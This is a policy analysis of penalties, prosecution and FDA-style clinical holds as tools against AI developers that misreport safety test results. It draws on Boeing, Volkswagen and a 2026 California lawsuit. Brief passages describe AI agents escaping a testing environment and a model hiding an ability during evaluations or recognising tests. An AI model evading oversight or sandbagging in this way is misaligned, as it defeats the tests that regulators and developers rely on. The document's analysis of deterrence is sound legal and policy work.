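A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in turnover has a new model that did badly on a safety test. Reporting the result honestly would delay the release by several months. Hiding it is worth $300 million to the company, which has a 20% chance of being caught and penalised. To deter the company, the penalty must therefore exceed $300 million ÷ 0.2, or $1.5 billion.

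| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Chance at which expected cost equals the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at the $1 million cap | $1 million | $200,000 | None |
| $1 million a day for one year | $365 million | $73 million | 82% |
| $1 million a day for 1,500 days | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 20% |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million | 25% |

The $1 million cap is 1,500 times too small to deter. Better detection would not make it sufficient, since a company certain to pay the fine would still come out $299 million ahead. The original California figure of $10 million would also have been too small.

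The expected cost of the daily penalty equals the gain after 1,500 days, a little over four years, so the penalty deters only violations that last longer than that. After one year, the expected cost is less than a quarter of the gain. Developers usually replace a leading model well before four years, and a false report about a model that nobody uses any more may not count as a continuing violation. A daily rate is therefore better suited to a missing document, where the company can see the penalty growing and stop it by filing, than to a lie that nobody has noticed.

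Daily penalties can also discourage companies from confessing. Suppose the company expects the false report to stay up for 1,500 days if it keeps quiet, at an expected cost of $300 million. If it confesses on day 100, it is certain to owe a penalty, but of at most $100 million, so confessing costs less than keeping quiet. By day 400, confessing costs up to $400 million, and keeping quiet has the lower expected cost. A reduced penalty for companies that come forward would remove this effect.

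Of the realistic options, the 3% fine comes closest to deterring, but its expected cost is $60 million too low. The break-even fine would be 3.75% of turnover. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the fine at 3% and raise the chance of a penalty from 20% to just over 25%.

That chance is the product of three others. If there is a 50% chance that anyone discovers the hidden result, an 80% chance that the government then sues and a 50% chance that it wins, the overall chance of a penalty is 20%. Protection for whistleblowers and powers to demand test logs make discovery more likely, and the logs also make the government more likely to win. If the overall chance rose to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall to $600 million and the European fine would be twice what was needed. The $1 million cap would still be far too low to deter.

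### What the calculation leaves out

A company caught lying about safety also loses customers, staff and investors' trust, and these losses can be much larger than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined US companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances and estimated that the reputational damage was more than seven times the total legal penalties. But the victims in those cases were investors, who could punish the company by selling its shares. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational loss for environmental violations, which mostly harmed outsiders.

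A false safety submission would worry business customers, because the model might have hidden flaws, but the people at risk from a biological attack are mostly not the developer's customers. In the example, the 3% fine would deter if exposure also cost the company just over $300 million in lost business and lawsuits. Under the $1 million cap, those losses would have to reach about $1.5 billion, so deterrence under the state laws depends almost entirely on losses that the laws do not set.

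Private lawsuits and suits by other governments also add to the cost. A customer who relied on a false safety claim might sue for the loss, but someone who only faced a higher risk of catastrophe would struggle to show any injury. If the catastrophe occurred, the damages could exceed everything the company owned, and the amount it couldn't pay would not deter it.

Uncertainty about the law can weaken or strengthen deterrence. If the 20% in the example is only the chance of discovery, and the company's lawyers see an even chance that a court would treat the report as an honest opinion, the chance of a penalty falls to 10% and the penalty needed to deter doubles to $3 billion. The same uncertainty frightens careful companies, which may fill their reports with hedges to avoid an accusation. High maximum penalties are easier to defend for deliberate lies than for careless mistakes, because honest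 companies don't have to worry about telling a deliberate lie by accident.

The calculation also uses the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for the worst breaches, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of the company's turnover. If the Commission imposed a quarter of the maximum in the example, the fine would be $300 million and the expected cost $60 million.

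Finally, the condition compares the penalty with the company's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A lie worth $300 million to a developer could expose the public to losses many times greater. That is a reason to set the maximum penalty well above the break-even point rather than fine-tune it, especially as nobody can measure the 20% confidently.

### Who may impose a penalty

The Commission can impose an Article 101 fine itself, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and hearing the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A US agency has less freedom to impose fines itself, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases.

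In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because civil penalties exist to punish, which was historically the work of courts with juries. The offence also resembled common-law fraud. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", such as tax collection and immigration, but refused to apply it.

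A penalty for lying in a safety report looks very much like the one in *Jarkesy*, so courts would probably strike down a statute that let the Commerce Department collect fines for false statements on its own authority. Congress might have more room to let an agency punish late filing, which has no obvious counterpart in the common law.

The Court returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile carriers to pay a total of nearly $200 million over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T. The carriers paid and appealed, arguing that they were entitled to a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others upheld the orders against the other three carriers.

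The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the orders did not bind anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) describes them as merely statements of the FCC's views. A carrier that refuses to pay owes no interest or extra penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Justice Department has five years to sue for the money, and it must then prove the whole case to a jury, which owes no deference to the agency's findings. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have refunded the carriers, because they had paid believing they had to.

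Congress could therefore let the Commerce Department investigate a false submission, hear the developer and issue a provisional penalty. Officials who understand models would establish the facts, and many companies would pay to avoid a trial. But a determined company could refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sued. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Justice Department might decline because it lacked resources or had other priorities. Congress could address this by letting the Commerce Department bring its own lawsuits, or by letting the company choose between the Commerce Department's procedure and a jury trial.

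The FRONTIER Act as introduced avoids the constitutional problem by giving the Commerce Department no power to fine. Only the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive developers' reports, could sue for penalties. Either could also ask for an injunction, a court order that could require the developer to correct the report.

Allowing many enforcers raises the chance that one acts, but the bill gives the federal government priority. A state must normally notify the federal government before it sues. It cannot sue if the US attorney general has already sued over the same violation, and its case stops if the attorney general sues later. The state's case resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could probably block a state's case by filing its own and settling it for a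 small sum. Requiring a judge to approve such settlements after hearing from the state would reduce this risk.

State laws raise less of a jury problem because the Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts. In California, enforcement depends entirely on the attorney general's office, so a developer that hides a test result goes unpunished if the attorney general is busy, unconvinced or unaware.

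### The record so far

No news report by early December 2026 described a penalty against a frontier developer under SB 53. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August, and a fine within four months would have been very quick.

California has instead used older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California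 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's $1 million cap applies to neither claim. Attorney General Bonta alleges, in part, that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

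Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unlike a fixed cap, the amount surrendered rises with the company's gain. But giving up profits can deter by itself only if the company is sure to be caught. The hypothetical developer, caught one time in five, would still keep its $300 million the other four times. If it also had to pay a 3% fine when caught, the total would be $1.5 billion, exactly the amount at which it would break even on average.

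The lawsuit came less than four months after public disclosure, which is fast. But the case is weak evidence of how likely a hidden test result is to be caught, because this breach had an outside victim and OpenAI disclosed its own part in it.

### Escalating sanctions

A large penalty deters only if companies believe that the regulator will use it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes this point central and proposes a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution. At the top, it can suspend or revoke the company's licence. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to comply.

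Their argument is partly about motives. Many managers want to obey the law, or at least to be seen as responsible, and a regulator that punishes first teaches them to hide problems and fight every request. Others respond only to cost. Officials can rarely tell in advance which kind of manager they are dealing with, so it makes sense to try the cheap, cooperative approach first and escalate if it fails.

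Escalating sanctions also make a regulator's threats more credible, because each can be proportionate to the violation. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it on a modest violation, and companies know this. The drastic sanction still matters, because persuasion works better when both sides know the regulator can eventually use it.

The EU AI Act includes most of these steps for model providers, up to withdrawing a model from the market. New York's higher penalty cap for repeat violations is a small move in the same direction. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lacks the middle steps. A formal warning with a deadline to correct the error would often be enough for a missing test description or a careless figure.

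The enforcement pyramid is weaker against catastrophic risk because it relies on the regulator learning how a company behaves over repeated dealings, and the first serious lie about a dangerous model may be the only one that matters. Regulators should therefore normally start with mild sanctions, as Ayres and Braithwaite prefer, but not when a developer deliberately deceives them. A developer that mistypes a score can be sent a warning letter, but one that knowingly hides a result showing that its model helps people make a weapon should face the civil penalty at once.

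### Smaller firms and the price of lying

Opponents of large fines argue that they burden smaller firms most, since $1 million a day would bankrupt a start-up but barely affect a company with $40 billion in turnover. The FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism because its duty to publish model reports has no revenue threshold. At that rate, a developer with $20 million in annual revenue could owe a full year's revenue after 20 days. The bill also does not list factors for a court to consider when setting a penalty below the maximum.

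A fine based on turnover scales with the company's size, but the maximum fine under Article 101 does so only above €500 million in turnover. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, so a provider with €30 million in turnover could in theory owe half of it. This is unlikely for an honest mistake because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its penalty altogether, which goes too far, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. It is better to require courts to consider ability to pay while keeping a serious penalty for deliberate lies. Few companies that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations are small in the ordinary sense.

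The opposite complaint is that large companies treat fines as a cost of business. Gneezy and Rustichini tested a version of this in ten Israeli day-care centres (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were paying for a service, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. AI developers may not respond as parents did, but a $1 million cap could similarly lead them to treat the penalty as a fee for not complying.

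Even a very large fine may change little. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. This was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the share that Article 101 allows. Facebook's share price rose on the day the news broke, which suggests that investors saw no threat to the business itself. The rise does not prove that the fine did Facebook no harm, because investors had already expected a penalty of that size.

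Higher fines for repeat violations and the surrender of profits make it harder for a company to treat the penalty for lying as a business expense, and an injunction can require changes that a company cannot avoid by paying. But fines have a limit, which the lawyer John Coffee called the deterrence trap in 1981. If the chance of being caught is low enough, the fine needed to deter lying is more than the company can pay. For a developer with $500 million in assets, a $1.5 billion fine is no more of a threat than a $500 million one. A fine that bankrupted the developer would also hurt employees and customers who had no part in the lie, while the executive who approved the report might already have left with a bonus.

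## Criminal liability for lying to a safety regulator

A company can pay an executive's fine, but the executive must serve a prison sentence personally. Prosecutors can therefore punish the executive who approved a false safety report even if the developer is bankrupt or the executive has left. They also have better ways to find out what happened. They can obtain a search warrant and seize computers without warning, summon employees before a grand jury (a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges), and offer a junior employee leniency for testimony against a senior one.

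The drawback of criminal liability is the higher standard of proof. Evidence that an executive probably knew a report was false can win a civil case but should lead to an acquittal in a criminal one. Companies are easier to convict than individuals. Prosecutors have to prove what an individual knew, but US federal law generally holds a company responsible for a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

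### The general offence, element by element

The general US offence of lying to the federal government goes back to a law of 1863. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a court can fine an individual up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or up to twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. The hypothetical developer that gained $300 million by hiding a test result could therefore be fined $600 million. If the chance of paying were 20%, the expected fine would be $120 million, well below the gain. A criminal conviction is also less likely than a civil penalty, so the threat of prison would have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

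Suppose a developer files an incident report with the Commerce Department saying that a dangerous escape began in a customer's product, but the executive who wrote the report knows the escape began in the developer's own laboratory. Prosecutors would have to prove five elements.

Prosecutors would first show that the executive made a statement. This is easy, because the offence covers spoken and written statements, sworn or unsworn, even if no law required them.

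The statement must also be false, which raises the same difficulties with opinions as the civil rules do. Courts also recognise a narrow defence for literally true statements. If every figure in a report is accurate but the whole is misleading, prosecutors may have to charge the executive with concealing a fact instead. They must then prove that a statute, regulation or official form imposed a duty to disclose that fact to the government. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require a model report to give the results of risk assessments, but it does not expressly require the developer to say which version of the model it tested. The Commerce Department could close much of this gap by using a regulation or form to ask for the version tested and the safeguards in place.

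The third element is materiality. A statement can be material even if the agency did not believe it or never read it. A false location would be material if the department was deciding whether to order a new assessment or restrict the developer's internal use of the model. The power to halt a model makes lies about the model easier to prosecute because it gives officials a decision that the lies could affect.

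Prosecutors must also prove that the executive acted "knowingly and willfully". Some courts require proof only that the person lied deliberately, while others also require proof that they knew the conduct was unlawful. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to meet the stricter standard everywhere, though they don't have to show that the person knew which law applied. Three federal appeals courts also require an intent to deceive. A typing error is not a crime under any of these readings. An executive who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided learning it might still be guilty, because several courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

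Finally, the statement must concern a matter within federal jurisdiction. Courts read this broadly, requiring only that the agency had power to act on the subject. The Justice Department's *913. Department or Agency* adds that prosecutors need not prove the speaker knew a federal agency was involved.

Prosecutors used section 1001 in a nuclear power case that closely resembles one over a false AI safety report. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was deciding whether the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio could keep running past the end of the year without a safety inspection. Plant staff assured the NRC that past inspections had been adequate, and the plant stayed open until February 2002. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten nearly through the reactor's six-inch steel cap, according to Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008). The plant's operator admitted that the government could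 prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) reports that the operator paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

Prosecutors had mixed results against individuals. A jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, on three counts, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Geisen* (2010). He received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted the engineer Andrew Siemaszko on three of five counts. A third defendant, the contractor Rodney Cook, was acquitted. The offence clearly covers lies told to keep a dangerous machine running, but here prosecutors charged engineers and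 a contractor rather than senior executives, and Geisen did not go to prison.

### Federal filings, state filings and published reports

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act contains one criminal penalty, in section 8(m)(3), for wilfully violating an emergency order. The bill provides only civil penalties for false reports, so a prosecutor would have to rely on section 1001 or another general offence. The civil penalties would not prevent this, since US courts generally let prosecutors choose between overlapping laws. Oddly, a lie that kept the government from issuing an order to halt a model would usually carry a maximum of five years in prison, compared with ten for defying the order.

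How far section 1001 reaches depends on who receives the statement and whether a federal agency has any power over the subject.

| Statement | Recipient | Does section 1001 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report under the FRONTIER Act bill | Commerce Department | Yes |
| Answers during voluntary testing by CAISI | Commerce Department | Yes |
| Answers to a licensed verifier under the bill | Private body under federal supervision | Probably |
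| Model report under the bill, published with redactions | Public, with a full copy to the Commerce Department | Yes, for the full copy |
| Model report under the bill, published in full | Public | Probably, but untested |
| Incident report under California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Probably not |
| Safety framework published under SB 53 | Public | Probably not |

Section 1001 already applies to what developers tell CAISI under their voluntary agreements. A developer can decline to answer CAISI's questions, but an employee who knowingly gives a false answer about a model's test results risks prison. The statute would also cover the independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, who would send their assessments directly to the Commerce Department. The bill sets no civil fine for a dishonest verifier, but a verifier that lied in an assessment could be prosecuted under Section 1001.

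Courts have allowed prosecutions under section 1001 for false reports sent only to a state when a federal agency had authority over the state programme. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), the defendant ran a water plant in Oklahoma and reported cloudiness readings for samples that nobody had taken or tested. He filed the reports with the county health department, which passed them to the state. He argued that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had handed enforcement to Oklahoma, but the court upheld his conviction because the EPA had written the reporting rules, kept its own power to enforce them, audited the state's records and gave the programme between $500,000 and $700,000 a year. Other appeals courts took the same view of false statements to state officials about drinking water in *United States v. White* (2001) and *United States v. King* (2011).

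No federal agency wrote SB 53's reporting rules, funds California's work under the law or can enforce it, so a lie told only to the state is probably outside section 1001. State criminal law may apply instead. New York, for example, makes it a felony to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement and intending to defraud the state. This could cover a false incident report under the RAISE Act, which itself provides only civil penalties.

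A false report is harder to prosecute if the company only publishes it and does not send it to an agency. The Justice Department's *906. Jurisdictional Requirements Satisfied* lists three possible links to the federal government, any one of which is enough: the agency had power to act on the statement, the speaker intended a connection with the government, or the speaker meant to induce government action. A model report published under the FRONTIER Act would have a good chance of qualifying, because federal law would require it and the Commerce Department could restrict the model in an emergency. A developer that redacted its report would also have to send the department the full copy, which would easily qualify. That developer would therefore be more clearly exposed to prosecution than one that published everything. Congress could remove this oddity by requiring developers to file every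 model report with the department.

If a company lies in a published report to get money from customers or investors, prosecutors can also consider wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They must prove a scheme to obtain money or property, and misleading a regulator about danger is not enough by itself.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, an automated flight-control system that could push the nose down. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration that MCAS worked only in a narrow range of high-speed conditions, but it had expanded the system to work at low speeds too. The FAA, unaware of the change, left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the system was also missing from airlines' manuals.

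In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a fine of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

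Prosecutors charged only one of the two employees, the chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. In a 2016 message to a colleague about MCAS, he wrote that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then learned the truth and kept it from the FAA. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud. The judge had already dismissed two other counts.

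In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the new terms as another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality.

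Prosecutors defended the deal partly by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure the accountability that public safety required, but he held that he had no power to block it and dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. It refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains that the court called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now calls it too late.

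Boeing's admission did not help prosecutors much against Forkner, because a company can accept blame for "its employees" without showing what any one of them understood. At a frontier developer, too, different employees know different things. The team that discovers a dangerous ability may not write the report, and the executive who deals with the regulator may see only a summary. Even a message that looks like a confession can have an innocent explanation if the writer had incomplete information at the time.

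### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told California officials the truth.

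In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software that cheated US emissions tests and later cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's US environmental office and misled regulators about the software, received seven years.

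More senior people were harder to convict. US prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. Rupert Stadler, who had led Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, confessed in a German court in 2023 and received a suspended sentence. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal became public, another German court convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

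Prosecutors did better in the Volkswagen case than in the Boeing case mainly because the deception was built into the product. Software that recognises an emissions test has to be written deliberately, so the code itself was evidence of intent, and Liang could explain who had asked for it. The dispute in the Boeing case was over what Forkner had understood from incomplete information.

An AI prosecution could resemble either case. If staff trained a model to hide an ability during evaluations, the training records would be evidence of intent, as Volkswagen's software was. If a model learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, prosecutors would have to prove when particular people found out and what they said afterwards. Rules that require developers to keep test logs and drafts therefore matter even more for criminal cases than for civil ones.

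### Requiring executives to certify

Lawmakers can make knowledge easier to prove by requiring a senior person to vouch for a document. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the certification is wilful.

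An executive who certifies a report cannot later claim never to have read it. Many chief executives also ask their subordinates to certify their own parts of the business, which leaves a record of who vouched for what. But prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

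The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media and search services, allows a court to convict a manager over a false answer to the regulator without proof that the manager knew it was false. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. The company commits an offence if it gives information that it knows is materially false, or is reckless about whether it is true. The named manager also commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent this, such as checking the answer. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime to destroy or alter requested documents to obstruct Ofcom.

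The FRONTIER Act as introduced requires the lead auditor and the lead verifier to sign their reports, but it does not require anyone at the developer to certify a submission. A useful certificate for AI developers would be short and factual. A named executive would confirm which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and that the report disclosed every result that contradicted its conclusion. The executive should not have to certify that the model is safe, because that is a prediction nobody can honestly guarantee.

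The reasonable-steps standard suits a narrow certificate like this one, since the executive can meet it by asking the testing team for its results and any dissenting views. It would be harsh if applied to a broad promise of safety, because a jury might decide after a disaster that another precaution had been reasonable. Representative Jayapal's proposal for quarterly safety certification under penalty of perjury would need similarly narrow wording to be fair.

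### Fear of prosecution and honest reporting

The main objection to criminal liability is that it makes people say less. Engineers who expect a prosecutor to read their messages will raise concerns by telephone, and lawyers will delay an incident report until they have checked every sentence. The regulator then learns about danger later. Forkner's messages and the charges against Siemaszko, whom EHS Today describes as a whistleblower in the Davis-Besse case, give engineers some reason to worry.

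Aviation offers the best evidence on this point. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington, DC, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly missed the hill, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon concluded that pilots would not trust the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, and it waives the penalty only if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had a clean record over the previous five years.

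In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic staff from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, with exceptions that included gross negligence and accidents. Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) records that the national air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Publicity and an easier reporting process may explain part of the increase, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. But the rise is large enough to make credible the objection that the threat of punishment discourages reporting.

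These schemes protect honest mistakes but leave deliberate lies punishable. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and a pilot who invents an account of an incident gets no protection. A true statement cannot violate Section 1001, so the law does not stop an engineer from reporting a frightening test result. Uncertainty about how prosecutors will read old messages and laws that punish carelessness threaten candour more than a ban on wilful lying does.

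The FRONTIER Act's reporting system is less reassuring than NASA's. State attorneys general, who would have the power to sue, could be among those who read a company's incident report. The bill also lets members of the public, presumably including engineers, report incidents confidentially, but it doesn't protect them from penalties. A better design would keep the company's compulsory report, with criminal penalties for wilful lies, and add a voluntary channel for individual staff, run by a body with no enforcement role. The law could bar prosecutors from using a voluntary report against the person who filed it, unless that person had lied in it or committed a serious crime.

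Someone who has already lied also needs a reason to correct the record. A witness who lies in a federal court can sometimes escape prosecution by promptly admitting it, but section 1001 has no such provision. Under Justice Department policy since 2025, companies can avoid prosecution if they disclose misconduct, cooperate and repair the damage, but the policy does not bind the courts or guarantee anything to individual employees. Congress could protect a person from prosecution if they correct a false submission within 30 days, before any investigation begins and before anyone has suffered harm. For a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous, learning the truth within a month is usually more useful than a conviction years later. The company should still owe a civil penalty, because a dishonest executive might otherwise lie and wait to see whether anyone became suspicious.

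## Stopping work because a submission is inadequate

A developer can submit an honest safety report that leaves out the most important test. Because nobody has lied, prosecutors have nothing to charge, and a fine after release would come too late to fill the gap. To deal with this, a regulator needs the power to stop the work until the developer supplies better evidence.

A power to halt work because a submission is inadequate moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. If a law allows a halt only for proven danger, the regulator must find the proof, and the developer can carry on while the danger is unknown. If the law allows a halt for inadequate evidence, a missing test can be grounds for one. The regulator still has to say what is missing and why it matters, but it doesn't have to establish whether the model is dangerous. The developer has the model and can usually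 find that out more cheaply.

Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $150 million, and the missing test might prevent an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the accident is above 1.5% ($150 million ÷ $10 billion). A regulator that had to prove danger on the ordinary civil standard would need to show a probability above 50%. The drawback of allowing delays at a 1.5% chance is that more than 98 of every 100 would hold back a model without preventing an accident.

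### The clinical hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already stops drug trials because of inadequate submissions. A company that wants to try a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application, which contains the trial plan, results from animals, manufacturing details and a brochure that tells the trial's doctors about the risks. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the company may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way.

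For a Phase 1 trial, usually the first in people, section 312.42 of the regulations lists five grounds for a hold:

- The trial exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The doctors running it are not qualified.
- The brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks the required information that the FDA needs to assess the risks.
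- A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

Only the first ground requires the FDA to find that the trial is too dangerous. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists examples of inadequate evidence, including animal studies that do not support the planned dose and an impurity that the company has not described well enough for anyone to judge the hazard. The drug may be harmless in both cases. For larger, later trials, the FDA can also object that the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives.

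The FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before issuing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The head of the review division makes the decision and cannot delegate it, according to the FDA's staff manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). The FDA can give the order by telephone, but within 30 days it must give the company written reasons and the steps the company has to take.

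A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or one part of a trial. For example, the FDA might block a higher dose and let a lower one continue. When the agency suspends a trial, the company may not enrol anyone new, and patients already on the drug should stop taking it unless the FDA decides they are safer continuing.

To end the hold, the company sends a response that addresses every deficiency. FDA staff have 14 days to tell the company if the response is incomplete, and the agency must answer a complete one within 30 days of receiving it. It can lift the hold, keep it or replace a full hold with a partial one. If the answer is late, the company must still wait, unlike with a new trial, which can start if the FDA does not respond. The company can ask the agency to reconsider. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for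 a year, the FDA can make the application inactive.

The hold also lets the FDA require answers to its questions. The agency can ask for more data at any time, but its requests are only advisory unless they come with a hold order.

### How often holds occur and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Problems with manufacturing and product quality were the most common reason for a hold, ahead of trial design and animal toxicology.

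A separate FDA centre reviews biological products and issues holds more often. It put 26% of applications on hold in fiscal 2021 and 22% in fiscal 2022, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Holds can also begin after the first month. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022, 259 full and 121 partial.

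The evidence on duration comes mostly from holds that companies announced publicly. Among 39 holds on early cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, the median time to resolution was 74 days for those over toxicity and 108 days for those over manufacturing. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80% by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months, which excludes the holds still in place. Small companies with one important product have the strongest reason to announce a hold, so these figures may not represent holds in general.

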